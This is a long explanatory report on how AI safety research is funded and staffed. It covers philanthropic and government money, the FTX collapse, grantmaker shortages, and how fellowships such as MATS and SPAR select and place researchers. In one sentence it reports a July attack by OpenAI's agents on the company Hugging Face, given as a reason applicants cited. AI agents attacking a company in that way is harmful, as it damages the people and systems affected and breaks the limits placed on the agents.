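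SFF, which gets most of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has been the second-largest funder for much of the field's history. It gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 and $13 million in 2024. The $35 million figure for 2025 is a little too high because it includes grants outside AI; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of that year's money went to AI. The LTFF is much smaller but has funded many people's first work in the field, often supporting individuals to study or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The LTFF was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022.

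Relying on one couple's fortune ties the field's budget to their investments. Open Philanthropy lost about half of its available assets during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell. It also ties the field to one organisation's judgement. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it was "playing catch-up". The article also says that Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund some conservative policy groups, and that a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors.

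### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had another very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund opened in February and had awarded about $32 million to AI safety by August, more than a quarter of Open Philanthropy's published total for the whole year. Its grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell.

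FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others had to return it. Open Philanthropy funded some of the affected grantees, but it paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023 and became stricter about what it would fund. Several new funders appeared in 2023, including Manifund, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the commitments of four of them at $8.5 million to $9.7 million, and not all of that was for AI.

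Grants for the long-run future, including those for work on pandemics, were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022 after adjusting for inflation, according to a reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025). The actual fall was probably larger, because the dataset leaves out the Future Fund.

There is little sign that growth slowed in 2023 and 2024, as it should have if it had closely followed philanthropic money. The number of active student groups rose from about 30 in November 2022 to about 70 two years later, and about 440 of the people in McAleese's 2025 headcount worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. However, his count would miss layoffs in 2023 at organisations that later rehired.

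### Governments and AI companies

Governments funded part of the growth after FTX collapsed. On 24 April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. This was more than twice Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants for that year, though the money was not all for 2023. The British, European and American government bodies employ 135 of those 440 people, almost a third. Few of these jobs depended on philanthropists' money, but philanthropists had earlier supported many of the people in them. 80,000 Hours notes that the institutes recruited heavily from non-profits, where staff had gained their experience on grant-funded fellowships and research programmes.

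Governments have also paid for research elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

The labs rarely publish what they spend on safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller British company, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied a guess at the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. Applying the same method to the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found in 2026, at $400,000 to $600,000 each, gives about $150 million to $220 million. If only a third do safety research in the narrow sense, the total is still $50 million to $75 million. The labs may therefore have been the field's largest source of money after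 Coefficient.

High salaries at AI labs also raise costs for other employers. Coefficient Giving says some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. It now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, so doubling grants will create fewer than twice as many jobs.

### Did new AI systems set off the growth?

People in the field have long credited its growth to particular events. In early 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that the field had been growing quickly since *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The growth was quick in percentage terms, but the field started with a few dozen people.

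OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, around when the field's growth sped up. EleutherAI formed that year and Anthropic the next, and Open Philanthropy's published grants rose from $19.6 million in 2020 to $90.8 million in 2021. But safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences was 0.7% in both 2020 and 2021. GPT-3 may have prompted people who already followed AI risk to start organisations, but drawn few other researchers into the field.

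Earlier grants, rather than GPT-3, could also explain the growth in 2020 and 2021. Coefficient Giving says that in its early years too few people worked on the subject, and nobody was sure what they should do. It therefore paid for training and small research centres, including a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS. The first MATS programme had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Such spending takes years to produce researchers, so large grants in 2017 and 2019 could have contributed to growth in 2021 and 2022.

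There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT set off the growth. LessWrong's traffic doubled in the year to April 2023, and safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. A delay of about a year is to be expected, since researchers have to run experiments, write them up and wait for reviewers. Philanthropy does not explain this jump well, because published AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF came to about $80 million in both 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's technical giving rose from $46 million to $157 million, but only in 2025. Unpublished grants could have risen earlier, but Open Philanthropy said that its giving on catastrophic risks had not yet increased much in 2023.

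ChatGPT attracted attention, and it and its successors also gave researchers systems whose failures they could study directly. Companies had commercial reasons to want those failures fixed. Coefficient Giving says that progress in AI itself increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety and gave them better tools. These changes could have produced many of the new papers even without public attention.

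ChatGPT's release explains the growth of student groups less well. The number of groups had almost doubled in the months before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the Harvard and MIT groups were already growing fast that autumn. Funding and established effective altruism groups are more likely causes.

Two open letters followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The British taskforce came between them, so the May statement cannot have prompted it. Either letter could have helped bring in researchers or make politicians take the subject seriously, but both appeared within six months of ChatGPT's release, so their effects can't be separated from ChatGPT's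 in yearly figures.

The connection between events and applications is more direct in 2026. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says many applicants mentioned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, or the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. This is unusually good evidence because the applicants gave their own reasons, but it doesn't show that the events caused the whole increase. The programme was growing, and chatbots have made applications quicker to write. Kairos says the number of strong applications also rose, but more slowly.

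More applications also don't necessarily mean more researchers. SPAR expects to accept well over 500 people, which leaves thousands of applicants without a place. Another surge of public interest would mostly increase the number turned away unless someone paid for more places and found more mentors.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

FTX's collapse removed one of the field's largest funders and offered the best chance to see what happens when philanthropic money disappears. But ChatGPT appeared 19 days later, and interest in AI took off. If hiring held up in 2023, the lost money may have mattered little, or the new interest may have made up for it.

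The causes also affect each other. Coefficient gives rapid AI progress as a main reason for increasing its grants, so funding rises after the same events that attract researchers. Grants can also help create those events. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, a month before the center's statement made headlines around the world, so philanthropy contributed to some of the public interest that followed. Grant totals and applicant counts can't separate these effects, especially with only about ten years of data and delays of unknown length.

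Most recent safety papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder, so most of the rise in papers probably did not depend directly on philanthropic grants. Independent non-profits, by contrast, have little to sell, and most could not employ their staff without grants, however many people wanted to join. Still, the years before 2020 suggest that money alone was not enough for these organisations.

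### Too few people to give the money away

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists staff totaling about 110 full-time equivalents, 70 of them at Coefficient, but that probably includes people who don't choose grants. Grantmakers check applicants' plans and references, look for people to start new projects, and follow up after the money arrives.

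In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. At $30 million each, Coefficient would need about 33 grantmakers to give away $1 billion.

The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that SFF brings in temporary grantmakers who give away millions after a month or two of work, and argued that if that works, Coefficient should be able to do it too.

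Muehlhauser answered that some of these organisations wanted to depend less on Coefficient, or had received money recently. He said others were waiting for a review, or could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time designing and starting organisations, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications. His reply suggests that the shortage is partly a choice, because Coefficient could spend faster by accepting weaker proposals but prefers to wait for better ones.

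Coefficient Giving says it has since found ways to spend faster without lowering that standard. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved one $10 million grant, for an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. It also makes larger grants. One $160 million grant takes much less staff time than 160 grants of $1 million, but it concentrates the money in fewer organisations.

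Founders are scarce too. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), said that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted to support. A new organisation then has to recruit staff, often from the same small group of experienced researchers. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 equal at least $500,000 per full-time worker in a field of 1,000 to 2,000 people, many of whom are already paid by a government or a lab. Some of that money will pay for computing, and much of it is for later years, so headcount will take time to catch up.

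The backlog could get much worse. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once the two companies are publicly traded. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year. By mid-2026, philanthropists had given it less than $5 billion in total.

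## How do newcomers train for research jobs?

Newcomers to AI safety research usually train through some combination of an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, a part-time project and a full-time fellowship. Some of these programmes have grown quickly. SPAR has gone from 38 participants in 2023 to an expected 500 or more in its latest round, and MATS from five fellows to about 120. But MATS made offers to only 5.7% of its summer applicants, and some fellowships accept about 3%.

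### From a first course to a research project

| Step | Examples | Usual length | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact, student groups | Several weeks, part-time | Free |
| Technical bootcamp | ML4Good, ARENA | One to five weeks, full-time | Free, usually with housing and meals |
| Hackathon | Apart Research | A weekend | Free |
| Part-time project | AI Safety Camp, SPAR | About three months | Free, but unpaid |
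| Full-time fellowship | MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, LASR, Astra, Anthropic Fellows | Nine weeks to six months | Pays a stipend, often with housing |

Few newcomers take every training step, and the order varies. Outside universities, they most often start with BlueDot's online courses, in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. MATS says its ideal applicant knows as much about the field as someone who has finished a BlueDot course. This makes a BlueDot course close to an informal entry requirement for MATS, although MATS also accepts people with no AI safety experience.

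Bootcamps teach the practical skills that reading groups leave out. ARENA brings about 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks to build and train neural networks and practise interpretability. ML4Good runs shorter courses in several countries.

Many people first try research through the part-time projects. AI Safety Camp has run them since 2018, at first in person and now online. At SPAR, applicants choose individual projects, answer each mentor's questions, and may then have a short interview. Kairos says SPAR is five times as big as when it took over the programme. SPAR could grow this much because its participants work remotely and part-time, and SPAR doesn't pay them. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, since a programme can add participants much faster than it can find good supervisors.

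Unpaid projects let people try research without leaving a job or degree, but they are harder for those who need paid work in the evenings. Remote participants also have fewer chances to meet people who might later hire them.

### What a full-time fellowship offers

Full-time fellowships pay participants to do research under a mentor, usually in Berkeley or London. The terms below for MATS, OpenAI and CBAI (the non-profit that supports the Harvard and MIT student groups) come from their own announcements. Pivotal's terms come from Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. The terms for LASR and Astra are less certain because they come from vivekstills's *Programs Directory*, a personal website.

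| Fellowship | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel |
| CBAI | Near Harvard | 10 weeks | $8,000 in total, housing and weekday meals |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | London | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 in total, meals, help with travel and housing |
| LASR | London | About 13 weeks | About £11,000 in total |
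| Astra | Berkeley | About 6 months | Fully funded |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 | Berkeley or remote | About 5 months | Stipend |

GovAI runs a three-month summer fellowship in London for people starting a career in AI governance. ERA also runs a paid, in-person fellowship.

Fellows at MATS spend the first weeks settling on a project with their mentor, whom they meet for at least an hour a week. A research manager helps when they get stuck. Fellows write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. One large group of mentors, from organisations including Anthropic and Redwood Research, starts with a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before saying which they prefer.

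MATS has added mentors faster than fellows. Its *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 and 100. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year and added two tracks, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations or do field-building. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

The labs have started fellowships too. Anthropic took its first fellows in March 2025 and aimed the programme mainly at mid-career technical people. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month in computing, which most independent researchers would find hard to raise. OpenAI's pilot began in September 2026.

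Many fellows stay on after the initial programme. About 75% of MATS fellows continue with funding for another 6 to 12 months, so someone can spend over a year there before needing a job. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months and accepted about 90% of applicants from its latest cohort. The extra time is useful because employers want people who can work with little supervision. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported on the EA Forum that organisations had too few senior researchers to mentor junior ones and were therefore extremely selective. Interviewees also thought AI was raising the standard for new researchers by automating some of the simpler work.

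### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed public figures on selection are for MATS's summer 2026 programme. They come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned set of analyses dated 10 May 2026. The set uses MATS's internal records but is on a separate website with no named publisher, so MATS may not have issued it officially.

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications to MATS for summer 2025. With 98 fellows, the acceptance rate was 6.7%, which is consistent with MATS's published figure of about 7% of people who completed every stage. MATS's page for the programme gives no application total.

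| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from a mentor, such as a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which removed fewer than one in ten.

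The biggest cut came in the second stage, when language models graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, which attracted three-quarters of applicants, MATS combined the grades into a weighted score:

- Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

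MATS then adjusted the research grade for relevance. Research close to the applicant's chosen topics kept its full value, research in a neighbouring area counted for 85%, and more distant research for 60%. If two applicants had identical grades but one came from a distant field, that person's score would be 20% lower. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start quickly. But MATS also says it looks for talent that traditional routes overlook, and the adjustment works against some of those people.

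Of the 804 people who reached the third stage, about 600 advanced because of their scores. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes several other routes that seem to account for most of the rest. For example, 118 people with lower scores advanced as extra candidates, and 14 advanced because they did well on a coding test.

In the third stage, applicants chose mentors or research groups, who reviewed the applicants and ranked those they wanted. Of the 189 people ranked, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The empirical track had the highest offer rate, at 6.4% of applicants, compared with 3.8% in policy and strategy and 2.2% in computing infrastructure. These groups overlap because people could choose several tracks.

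### How well the screening worked

The weighted score predicted mentors' choices moderately well. In the empirical track as a whole, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than one they did not rank 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This result is partly circular, because applicants with low scores rarely reached the mentors. Among those who reached the third stage, the figure was 68%.

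According to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, the language model also labeled each possible match between an applicant and a mentor on a four-step scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors almost never ranked applicants it recommended rejecting, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended advancing, so the model is much more useful for ruling people out than for picking fellows. Even its success with rejections is hard to judge, because mentors could see the labels and some may have passed over applicants because of them.

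*Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* examines whether the chosen applicants go on to do good research, by comparing applications to three earlier programmes with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. The analysis summarises this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. Still, most of the variation came from something the applications didn't capture.

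The coding test was the worst predictor of mentors' ratings. People with higher scores were more likely to get in, but among those who did, scores had almost no relationship with the ratings in any of the three programmes. Coding ability may still matter, because nearly all the fellows could program well and the data can't show how someone with a very low score would have done. But the results suggest that MATS gains little by preferring an excellent score to a good one, and the cross-part analysis of MATS selection recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

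Applicants were using language models too. MATS bans AI-written applications unless a particular test allows them, which applicants could reasonably find odd, since a language model may grade their essays. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants checked. Such programs make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to correct their English, so some of the 37% may have written their own answers. The program flagged some applicants' answers about how their work would reduce risks from AI, and 5.1% of those applicants were later ranked, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers it classified as human-written. The flagged answers may have been worse, or reviewers may have marked them down for seeming AI-written.

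### Two thousand fellows in a field of about the same size

Technical research fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the whole field has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 full-time equivalents. These figures don't show that the programmes are training enough people to double the field in a year, because the first counts people who finish a fellowship and the second measures the amount of work done in the field.

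The number of graduates is a total over a year, so it isn't directly comparable to the field's headcount, which measures full-time work at a particular moment. If all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows worked full-time for 12 weeks, their research would add up to about 460 to 580 full-time equivalents over the year. The true figure is lower if those fellows include participants in remote programmes such as SPAR, who may work only a day or two a week.

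Some people also count more than once in the graduate total because they complete several programmes, though each adds at most one person to the workforce. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. It found similar links between governance programmes, including 13 people who had gone between GovAI and ERA. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes one person who had completed both LASR and MATS, and another who had done ARENA and MARS, a research programme in Cambridge.

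Some fellowship graduates were already working on safety, and others will return to a degree or another job. The number of fellows is therefore a good measure of how much training the field provides, but it doesn't reliably predict how many researchers the field will gain.

### Applying again and again

Pivotal accepts about 3% of its applicants and puts the rate at similar programmes between 1% and 5%. Some programmes are easier to get into, but the better-known ones have become more competitive. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it opened applications to everyone. SPAR accepted about 18% in autumn 2025, according to one applicant. Its latest round drew 6,000 applications, so 500 places would mean a rate of about 8%.

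With odds like these, people apply to several programmes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes applying to seven, which took about 61 hours. MATS took 22 hours, mostly spent on questions for individual mentors, and Astra took 17.5. Astra's process included a five-hour test in which applicants formed hypotheses about a research topic, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. ERA took 3.5 hours, including a recorded interview that gave applicants 30 seconds to think about each question and five minutes to answer.

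yeedrag received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra but not MATS, despite a perfect score on MATS's coding test. SPAR had first sent a rejection. It changed the decision only after two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag asked what had happened, and the cause seems to have been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. One person's experience says little about how often this happens, but an applicant who hadn't been in touch with the mentors would probably never have found out.

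Many applicants also reapply to the same programme. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up almost half of everyone ranked. The analysis plays down the difference among those who reached the third stage, but in the empirical track, returning applicants at that stage were still nearly twice as likely to be ranked (25.9% against 14.6%). They may have improved since their last attempt, or learned how to write a better application. The weakest applicants also probably gave up after their first rejection, which would make the rest look better even if nobody had improved.

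Pivotal argues that a 3% acceptance rate shouldn't deter people from applying, and offers a calculator to help them decide. The calculator multiplies the chance of getting in by how much more the fellowship would be worth than the alternative, then subtracts the cost of applying. In one example, a student has a 2% chance of getting in and would gain £12,500, so the application is worth £250 on average, well above the £80 at which the student values the four hours it takes. But £8,000 of the gain is the student's own guess at what contacts, experience and doing good are worth. Without it, the application is worth £90, only £10 more than the student's time.

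The calculation is more persuasive for someone considering a single application than for someone already making as many as they can. The latter may lose time for a more promising application by applying to a programme with a 3% acceptance rate. Most rejected applicants also get little or no feedback, so they can't tell whether they narrowly missed out or should try something else. Repeated rejection is also discouraging, a real harm that is hard to value in pounds.

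### Promising people who drop out

Nobody seems to know how many good candidates leave the field after being turned away. But applications predict mentors' ratings poorly, so selectors must sometimes choose the wrong people. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes an applicant who received many rejections before getting into MATS, and whose project there earned the first spotlight talk at the closing symposium. Someone less persistent might have stopped applying. It also recommends that programmes not tell rejected applicants they were impressive unless they mean it.

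More places would help, but several fellowships already leave places unfilled, apparently because they think too few applicants meet their standard. Better rejection letters would be an easier improvement. Almost every programme encourages people to reapply, and many recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good uses seven versions of its letter to give more specific advice, such as inviting overqualified applicants to teach or directing people to a more suitable subject. Even automated letters can tell applicants how close they came to being accepted.

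Programmes could also share more of the selection work. Astra already lets applicants reuse their MATS coding score and references. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, its shared database of applicants, with several organisations in the United States, and hopes to build a single application system for research programmes on top of it. Applicants would be able to see everything in their own profile and leave at any time. A more modest proposal is a short common form that screens out people with almost no chance anywhere before they spend hours on each programme's questions. Fellowships could also invite applicants whom another fellowship narrowly rejected straight to an interview.

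Training programmes could save time with little risk by sharing applicants' basic information and references. Sharing judgements of applicants is riskier because mentors want different things. In MATS's data, interpretability mentors put more weight on mathematics and research skills, while AI control mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills. A single score would suit neither group very well, and one programme's mistake could lead to rejection everywhere. Separate applications are tiring, but they allowed yeedrag to get a place at Astra after a rejection from MATS.

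## Do the training programmes produce working researchers?

Most people who finish a well-known research fellowship seem to go on to work in AI safety. MATS says 80% of those who took part before 2025 have done so, and a rough estimate across nine fellowships is about the same. But the main programmes have not published comparisons with similar people who didn't take part, so nobody knows how many would have entered the field anyway. Employers say they have plenty of junior applicants but too few people who can supervise them.

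### Where participants go

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 2025. It also followed up a group of fellows who had stayed on for four extra months in 2024. Christopher Clay examined the profiles of alumni from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. *2022 AI alignment course impact* traces the people BlueDot Impact accepted onto an introductory course.

| Source | People covered | Method | Result |
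|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, 46% of those from the first four programmes | Questionnaire | 49% working or interning on alignment, 29% researching it independently |
| MATS, extension follow-up | 18 of 36 fellows, about five months after finishing | Survey and interviews | 61% full-time on AI safety, 22% doing some safety work, 17% unemployed |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni who chose to reply | Questionnaire | High but contradictory figures |
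| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | 647 alumni of nine fellowships | Profiles, judged by eye | About 80% still in the field |
| BlueDot Impact | 342 people offered a place in 2022 | Online search and survey | 36% working roughly full-time on AI safety two years later |

BlueDot's share is lower than the others mainly because its course comes much earlier in a career. Its method is one of the better ones, because it looked for everyone it had offered a place to, including those who ignored its survey. (BlueDot gives the share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.)

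Clay's estimate also doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. He used AI tools to extract information from the profiles, then used his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. He describes the results as only directionally correct. About a third of his alumni came from MATS, so the estimate is less informative about the smaller programmes.

Of the alumni in Clay's sample, 21.5% had done another fellowship. About 12% had done one before and 11% did one afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 7% for MATS, 20% for ERA and zero for two of the smallest programmes. One reader argued that repeat fellowships are fine, since some people need three months to change careers and others need six. They could also mean that the first fellowship did not lead to a job.

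MATS's follow-up of its extension fellows shows how uncertain the next step can be, even for people who have passed two rounds of selection. Most of those surveyed as they finished wanted to join an existing safety organisation. Five months later, of the 18 who replied, six were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates. MATS gives two figures for the share with jobs at established organisations, 6% and 17%, which is either one person or three. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. These results date from December 2024, and there are now more jobs but also many more fellows.

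The figures from the 2025 survey, which should be the best source on recent alumni, don't make sense. A table in the unsigned analysis of MATS records, covering 106 of the respondents, implies that 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. A member of Anthropic's safety team could count as both, but not that many alumni can have joined the labs. The text beside the table puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+". According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, and the results should be treated as an upper bound.

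### How much the missing replies matter

Someone with a good job in AI safety has more reason to answer a survey from the programme that helped them get it. A simple calculation shows how much this could affect the 2024 result. The 72 respondents were 46% of about 157 alumni, and 78% of them were working, interning or doing independent research on alignment. The share for all alumni also depends on the 85 or so who did not reply:

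Share of all alumni = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × share of non-respondents

| Non-respondents working on alignment | All alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| 78% | 78% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 0% | 36% |

The estimates in the lower rows are probably too pessimistic, because Clay's figure of about 80% didn't depend on anyone replying. A range of 60% to 80% seems reasonable for the early alumni. MATS could narrow this range by looking up the missing 85 people, as BlueDot did with its students.

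The result depends as much on the definition of "working in the field" as on the missing replies. The 78% includes independent researchers, who range from people with a year's grant to people writing blog posts while they look for a job. Excluding them lowers the figure to 49% of respondents. One alumnus who had been applying for safety jobs for years told MATS that living on short grants was too stressful to try again.

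Publication rates are also hard to interpret. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, but the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which can be anything from excellent research to a few afternoons' work.

### Alumni who move to capabilities work

Some people who train in AI safety end up making AI systems more capable. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) described their work this way. MATS later reported that two more alumni from the same period had given this answer after the survey's data was collected. Two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of those two was also working on alignment. The third was at an incubator for companies meant to improve safety.

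Adding the late replies gives three people out of 74, or about 4%. Clay estimated that 4.5% of his alumni, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. One of the 18 extension fellows had taken a non-safety technical job at a lab. These counts are small, but the share is about one in 20 in all three cases.

It is harder to say how much this matters. On Clay's figures, about 18 alumni work in AI safety for every one in another role at a frontier lab, so that one person would have to do 18 times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good to cancel out the benefit. Someone who thinks the labs are racing towards catastrophe and that most safety research achieves little might believe that. But the programmes are only responsible for the careers they changed, so alumni who would have joined a lab or the safety field anyway shouldn't be counted on either side.

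### Would they have entered the field anyway?

When BlueDot's 2022 course began, 18 of its 342 participants were already working on AI safety, and by 2024, 123 were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course.

The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be good value if the figure is right. However, BlueDot based it on what people wrote in their applications and in a survey two years later. ChatGPT came out in between, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety because of it.

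Evaluations of other programmes are weaker still. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is a review of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist with no ties to any of them. None had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. LASR's claim that 90% of its alumni have worked in AI safety or security appears only in its recruitment posts. After the review was published, ML4Good released its own impact assessment, with a response rate and costs, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

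Programmes that address the question mostly do so by asking participants. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most important result, because people who are that determined are also the most likely to have found another way into the field.

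Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. This is a sensible aim if AGI is only a few years away, as he expects. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months, which is only modest evidence that the programme speeds people up.

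Kidd also pointed to new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, says it would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, thought something like their research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

A fellowship that helps someone get a job adds a researcher to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows find work in AI safety and 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then changed 20 careers. If employers could have filled half of those 20 jobs with equally good candidates, the field has gained ten researchers. Under other assumptions, the same 80% placement rate could mean anything from almost no gain to 80 extra researchers.

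### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The best practical test would compare the last people a programme accepted with the first people it rejected. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Applicants on either side of the cut-off should be similar, so if many more of those just above it later work in AI safety, the programme is the likely reason. Thomas-Walters proposes the following steps:

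- Choose an outcome in advance, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
- Take the scores that applicants received at the time.
- Look up what each person near the cut-off is doing now, using public information such as LinkedIn profiles and conference papers.
- Compare the people just above the cut-off with those just below it.

The programme would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. Otherwise the analysis would take little work, because the scores already exist and most outcomes are public. Readers suggested publicly registering the method beforehand, so that a programme can't run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results are flattering.

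The method works only if luck plays a large part near the cut-off, which it probably does. The analysis of MATS applications concluded that they are of little use for predicting how mentors will later rate a fellow. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later revised his ratings. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten. The senior researcher had initially considered one of the two who did best "below average".

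Small sample sizes are a bigger problem. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose it finds that 75% of those offered places and 65% of those on the waiting list are working in AI safety 18 months later. The ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Pooling four rounds of the same size would halve the margin to about seven points, enough to distinguish a ten-point effect from no effect. Smaller programmes would need to combine their data.

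A rejected applicant may also go to another fellowship, or get into the same one later. Of MATS's summer 2026 applicants, 26% had applied before. A comparison with rejected applicants would therefore show what MATS adds when Astra, LASR and Pivotal already exist. That is useful to someone deciding whether to fund MATS, but it would understate the value of fellowships as a whole.

Someone at ML4Good objected that studying borderline applicants only measures a programme's effect on the weakest people it accepts, while programmes exist mainly for their best few participants, who may achieve more than everyone else combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. A study of borderline applicants would be most useful for deciding whether to expand a programme, since the extra places would go to people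 like them.

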